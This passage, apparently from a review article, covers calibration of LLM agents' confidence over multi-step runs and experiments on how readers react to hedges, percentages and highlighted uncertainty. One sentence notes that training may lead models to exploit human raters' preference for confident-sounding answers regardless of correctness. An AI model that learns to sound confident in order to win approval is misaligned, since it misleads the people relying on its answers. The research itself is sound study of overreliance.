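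Better methods would need data on where runs go wrong, and such data is scarce. Of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only four evaluate every turn.

### Why multiplying the steps fails

Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds in 90% of runs, and the agent states 90% confidence at both. Its step confidences are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying them gives 0.81 for the whole task, but this is right only if the errors are independent. If both steps fail in the same runs, the task succeeds 90% of the time. If they never fail in the same run, the failures take up 20% of runs and the task succeeds 80% of the time. With ρ as the correlation between the two steps, the success rate is

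0.9 × 0.9 + ρ × √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.81 + 0.09ρ,

which is the formula used earlier for false claims that two models both accept.

The range of possible success rates for the whole task widens as steps are added. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying gives about 60%. The true rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 95%, if they always fail together.

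Lin, Lan and colleagues prove a limit on how far the true success rate can be from the product of the steps' average success rates. The limit is a sum with one term for each step after the first. Each term is the difference between how often that step succeeds when all earlier steps have succeeded and how often it succeeds overall. If each of the ten steps succeeds 95% of the time overall, but each step after the first succeeds 97% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, the limit is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. The true success rate is 0.95 × 0.97⁹ = 0.72, which is 0.12 above the product, 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

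The limit is of little use for long runs. In an example with 20 steps and a 90% success rate, a correlation of about 0.13 between each step and the steps before it raises the limit above 1, so it no longer rules anything out. Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent can often retry a search or close a file it opened by mistake.

In practice, stated confidences are rarely calibrated, and slight overconfidence at each step compounds. If an agent states 98% confidence at each of the ten steps but is right 95% of the time, multiplying its confidences gives a success rate of 82% instead of 60%. Lin, Lan and colleagues compared this effect with the effect of linked errors by giving Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated maths problems in one conversation. Over 150 chains, the product of its stated confidences averaged 84%. The product of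 its actual accuracies was 37%, and it solved all four problems in 42% of chains. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 47 percentage points, while ignoring the links between errors lowered it by only 5.

Links between steps matter more when later steps use earlier results. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a built-in planner can detect whether a step took the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probability of 20 steps without such a mistake was 0.62, compared with 0.49 from multiplying the probabilities for individual steps. For 50 steps, it was 0.27, about twice the 0.14 from multiplying.

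### Testing forecasts along the run

A developer can ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, instead of combining its confidences in the individual steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues call each of these moments a checkpoint and propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It is the expected calibration error from the first section, calculated over the forecasts from all checkpoints of all runs. It requires only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to grade individual steps.

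But pooling the checkpoints can hide errors, as mixing history and medical questions did in the section on stated confidence. Forecasts that are too low early in a run can cancel out forecasts that are too high later. Lin, Lan and colleagues therefore also report the average forecast minus the actual success rate at each stage of the run.

They tested four models. Two had up to six search steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The other two worked in ALFWorld for up to 50 steps. The last two columns give the average forecast minus the success rate in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence. On HotpotQA, "early" means the first two steps and "late" means the fourth step onwards. In ALFWorld, they mean the first ten and last ten steps.

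| Model and task | Runs | Successful (%) | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 65.7 | 0.125 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 71.7 | 0.248 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51.4 | 0.209 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 31.7 | 0.650 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were much too confident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. This can happen even when forecasts don't rise. Qwen2.5-32B's average forecast fell from 49% at step 1 to 45% at step 6, but only two of the 15 runs still going by then succeeded. Easy tasks end early, so an agent still working near its limit is probably in trouble, and its forecasts don't drop enough to reflect that.

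The step number alone therefore helps predict success. Lin, Lan and colleagues trained a simple statistical model that used only the step number, and in ALFWorld it clearly beat stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.77 compared with 0.29 for Llama. An AUROC of 0.29 means that higher confidence tended to go with failure. The gaps in the table imply that Llama's average forecast rose from roughly 60% to more than 80% during a run, while the longest runs mostly failed.

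On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, but their calibration error was more than 0.2 higher. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts had a slightly higher AUROC than the step number (0.59 compared with 0.56) and a higher calibration error (0.125 compared with 0.046), but neither difference was statistically reliable.

The comparison of calibration errors gives the step number an advantage, because the statistical model had learned from the outcomes of other runs and the agents hadn't. Recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts on such outcomes lowered its TC-ECE to 0.028, but the forecasts at step 6 were still 41 points too high. For Llama, recalibration brought the error below 0.001 by giving nearly every checkpoint the same forecast of about 11%. The section on stated confidence describes this kind of score, which is perfectly calibrated but useless.

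Other studies also find overconfidence, but their findings differ on how it develops. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models and found that they expected almost complete success at first, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual result but still overestimated it at the end. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ALFWorld results, because the late figures there leave out runs that had already finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Forecasts made before the task tended to separate success from failure better than reviews made afterwards, even though the reviews could draw on more information. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

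A warning may also come too late to help. In the ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than 10% of the runs succeeded. Lin, Lan and colleagues conclude that the agents had used too many of their 50 steps repairing the damage. Harder tasks probably contribute too, since they cause more mistakes and more failures.

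### Scoring a whole run

Some methods learn to score a run from examples of success and failure. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which works as follows:

1. Record the probability of every token the agent writes during the run.
2. Turn these probabilities into 48 numbers. They describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, how the first and last steps look, and how long the run is.
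3. Train a logistic regression, a weighted sum that a formula converts into a probability, on runs with known outcomes.

A version that discards the less useful numbers did best. The table compares it with the agent's stated confidence.

| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
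| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error almost disappeared, but the ranking hardly improved. HTC had probably learned mainly that the agent usually fails on these questions. On GPQA, a simpler method achieved much of the improvement in calibration. Rescaling only the last step's token probabilities reduced the error to 0.139.

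A trained score also depends on the tasks used to train it. When Zhang and colleagues trained HTC on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, its AUROC was still 0.645 but its calibration error was 0.504. The signs of failure it had learned were still useful on the new test, but the success rate was different. Training on seven datasets together worked better. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks not among the seven, the combined version had a lower calibration error than a version trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), though its AUROC was also lower (0.647 against 0.686).

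A model's internal states can add information that its token probabilities lack. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared HTC with two scores based on hidden states. One comes from a classifier trained on the hidden states at the end of each action, averaged over the run. The other measures how far the hidden states move between steps. The paper tested three open coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks, where running the code shows whether it works. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of the two hidden-state scores had the best AUROC. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the database tasks, the averaged hidden states reached 0.84 and HTC 0.74. Every test used the same kind of task as the training, so the results don't show whether these probes would work as well on new kinds of task, where earlier probes often did worse.

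HTC and the probes score a run after it has ended. Lin, Lan and colleagues also describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le that can update its estimate during the run and allows for repairs. It sorts the agent's situation into a few states and estimates how often it moves between them. Suppose an agent that is searching finds what it needs 70% of the time, has to search again 20% of the time and fails 10% of the time. Once it is writing, it succeeds 80% of the time, goes back to searching 10% of the time and fails 10% of the time. If r is the chance of eventual success from each state, then

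r(searching) = 0.2 × r(searching) + 0.7 × r(writing)

r(writing) = 0.8 + 0.1 × r(searching),

which gives 0.77 while searching and 0.88 while writing. The estimate is only as good as the choice of states. An agent that is writing from a wrong source would also get 0.88 unless the developer had given that situation its own state.

Even an accurate estimate of the risk of failure isn't enough to decide whether to interrupt the agent, because the decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of being wrong, and asking a person to check it always catches a mistake but carries a loss of 1 unit. If a mistake means reopening a file, a loss of 1, then continuing without the check has an average loss of 0.05, and the check isn't worth it. If a mistake means sending private data to the wrong person, a loss of 100, the average loss is 5, and the check is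 worth it. Lin, Lan and colleagues therefore argue that developers should estimate the benefit of stepping in as well as the risk of failure.

### Uncertainty that comes from outside the model

Anything an agent reads during a run can also be wrong. A database may be out of date, two search results may contradict each other, a tool may return only part of a file, and a customer may misremember an order number. If an agent relies on ten lookups, and each is independently wrong 2% of the time, all ten will be correct in only about 82% of runs, even if the agent itself makes no mistakes.

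Examining the model can't reveal errors in what its tools return. If a database lists last year's price, the agent will repeat that price in every sample with high token probabilities, and an ensemble of retrained models would read the same price. Hidden states may show how strongly the model relies on the price, but they contain no information about whether the shop has changed it. The developer has to look outside the model, for example by repeating the query, checking a second source or measuring how often the tool is wrong.

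Oh and colleagues include this outside part in their definition of a run's total uncertainty:

total = uncertainty of the request + Σ (uncertainty of each action + uncertainty of each reply).

The last term is hard to estimate. One experiment on τ²-bench used the agent's model to calculate how surprising the customer's messages were, and compared the results with those from the model that wrote the messages. The two distributions differed markedly, and the same experiment would probably be harder still with a human customer. The sum also counts harmless variety, such as a choice between equally good searches, just as entropy does for questions with several right answers.

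Tools can also change how confident an agent is in its mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. The table shows the model's average stated confidence in each setting on questions it got wrong in all three.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
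|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while code gives definite feedback, such as an error message. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths. It also tested only one small model.

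Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward for both accuracy and honest confidence. Under the reward R = Y − (c − Y)² from the section on stated confidence, right and wrong answers both score 0 when given with 0% confidence. Their version gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, so a right answer always scores higher. Training with rewards of this kind reduced the calibration error by up to 68% and raised the AUROC by up to 17%. An agent trained this way may learn how often search misleads it on average, but it still needs another source to find out whether the page it is reading is wrong.

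## What readers do with expressions of confidence

Readers may distrust a trustworthy response or rely on an untrustworthy one. A score can measure trustworthiness well without changing what readers trust. For example, a chatbot might compute a confidence of 0.2 for the answer "Sydney" but never display it. If it does display the number, the reader may misunderstand it, or understand it but have no better answer. Only experiments with readers can show whether a score helps them.

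### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers took the model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to participants. They used the probability of the chosen option for MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and P(True) for TriviaQA.

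The table covers the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Answers right (%) | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 55 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 50 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 63 | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the explanations did little better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates were further from the true accuracy than the models' were. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers had a calibration error of about 0.29, mostly from overconfidence, and readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

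The choice of questions may explain some of the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence about evenly, which probably made the models wrong more often than usual, and readers could not have known this. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because AUROC does not depend on the general level of the readers' estimates.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

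The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and stated confidence. In each, the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its real confidence. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words. A third kind, about nine words long, gave the answer and the level of certainty without any reasons.

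More confident wording and greater length both raised readers' confidence for all three models. But the longer explanations didn't help readers find the errors. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word ones. Some automatic graders penalise long answers, but these readers trusted them more. Training may encourage models to exploit such habits, since human raters often prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

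Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did, such as those for "not sure" explanations of low-confidence answers. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation, and nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording was reliably informative. People who used such a system might learn to pay more attention to its wording.

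Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. They followed the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.4, the other three average 0.2, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose A. A warning can improve a decision only if the reader has an alternative, such as a search engine, an expert or the option of not answering.

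### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers chose half of the answers at random and replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems".

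| Group | Agreed with the AI (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| "I'm not sure" on half | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| "It's not clear" on half | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 |

The first-person wording "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording had smaller, statistically insignificant effects in the same directions. The two wordings didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the first-person wording prevents more mistakes than the impersonal one. The first-person wording did make people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 for the impersonal wording.

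People without the AI did best, which is less surprising given how often the AI was wrong. Seeing a right answer raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%, but seeing a wrong one lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0%. Assuming those effects stayed the same, access to the AI would help only if it were right more than about 75% of the time.

Because the researchers assigned the doubt at random, it contained no information about which answers were wrong. It could help by making people check more, but it also put them off some right answers. Within the "It's not clear" group, the phrase raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. For "I'm not sure", the figures were 8.4 and 3.0. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and readers react in the same way. Adding the impersonal phrase to an answer chosen at random would then change accuracy by

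0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7 = −9.0 points,

and adding the first-person phrase would change it by −1.9 points. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they suggest that an accurate system should express doubt only when it has a score that can pick out likely errors.

Seeing doubt in some answers may also have made people more careful with answers that expressed none. When the AI was wrong but sounded sure, the "I'm not sure" group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw only plain answers. The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.

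### Numbers, labels and phrases

People attach widely varying numbers to the same verbal expression of probability, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a review of half a century of research. Small changes in wording can also affect whether people rely on an answer. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact order of similar phrases is uncertain.

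Readers disagree about what confidence numbers measure, even though numbers look more precise. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85%". Some took the number as the probability that the response was right. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, which would be a reason for readers not to check it themselves.

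In the main experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot response about gardening, physics or medication. The response was either right or wrong, and appeared with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a verbal statement of confidence, or nothing extra. Participants rated the accuracy of responses shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those shown with low confidence. Their ratings of right and wrong responses differed by about the same amount, even though the wrong medical response recommended a starting dose five times too high.

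Numbers had no clear advantage over words. How confidence was displayed made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the response was. People showed slightly less trust when they saw percentages than when they saw plain labels, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

Once participants learned whether the response was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on their trust. This is weak evidence against confidence displays, because a confidence estimate is of little use once the outcome is known. The small effects before participants knew the outcome are more discouraging. But Warren and colleagues measured impressions of a single screenshot and gave participants no decision to make, so the study did not test whether the displays improve decisions.

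### Highlighting doubtful passages

Some displays mark the doubtful parts of an answer rather than scoring the whole. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty displays at three levels of detail in an experiment with 192 people. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them, and they could follow links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, which GPT-4o mini had generated, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw the less probable words shaded red.

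| Display | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.7 | 31.0 |
| Whole-answer score | 76.6 | 55.1 | 21.5 |
| Score for each step | 82.0 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 31.3 |

Highlighting raised the share of answers people accepted by about 6 points, for right and wrong answers alike. The increase in overall agreement with the AI was significant, but people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. The scores may partly explain this, because the researchers used common methods that are often overconfident and did not select the answers for good scores. The experiment therefore tests typical displays, and a more accurate score might have done better.

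Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance. In the 2024 medical experiment, people who never saw the AI's answers still matched 58.4% of them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) avoided this problem by having 400 participants answer each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The questions were logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimates of the number of beans in a jar. Some participants saw a disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some received advice that left them to work out the final answer.

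These interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally on good advice too. Highlighting had the least effect of the three. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell when to follow the advice, and only on the logic problems. In some settings, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI than after the right one.

Highlighting can work better when it marks something the reader can act on. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting on 30 programmers using an AI to complete code. One marked the least probable tokens, and the other marked those that a separate model expected a programmer to edit. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits with the second kind. A low probability is a weaker sign that code needs work, because it may reflect only a choice of wording.

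*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, ranks them, explains the concern and suggests what to do next. Eighteen participants used both this system and plain confidence cues to check answers under a limited budget. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload. The experiment was small, and because it changed several features at once, it can't show whether the ranking, the explanations or the suggestions made the difference.

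In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had models highlight the facts from the question that supported their reasoning. The highlights helped readers with limited time recognise right answers, but also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A display that hid those inconsistencies could remove a useful warning.

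### Counting both kinds of mistake

A test of a confidence display should measure whether readers make better decisions with it. That requires two counts, wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, because a display that makes people more suspicious of everything will improve the first and worsen the second. If the system is right with probability a, and readers accept a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, their average loss is

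loss = a × (1 − r) × k_R + (1 − a) × w × k_W,

where k_R is the harm from rejecting a right answer and k_W the harm from accepting a wrong one. The table applies this to the acceptance rates that Villavicencio and colleagues measured. It assumes that readers would accept the same shares if the system were more accurate, which is a simplification.

| Display | AI right 50% of the time, equal harms | AI right 90%, equal harms | AI right 90%, accepting a wrong answer ten times as harmful |
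|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Whole-answer score | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Score for each step | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Highlighted words | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Reader accepts everything | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

In the middle column, highlighting appears to help, but only because it makes people agree more often with a system that is usually right. A reader who accepted every answer would do even better. When errors are ten times as harmful, the advantage of highlighting disappears. An experimenter should therefore compare a display with plain answers, with accepting every answer, and with people working without the AI, who did best in the 2024 medical experiment.

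Microsoft's design guidance advises developers to test measures against overreliance in context with the system's actual users, because these measures can backfire. Such tests should also record how much work people do. In one experiment, participants who saw a score for each reasoning step clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the comparison group. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%, and their accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 65.7%. The scores may have usefully reduced effort, but with 48 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a loss of accuracy larger than the 1.1 points observed.
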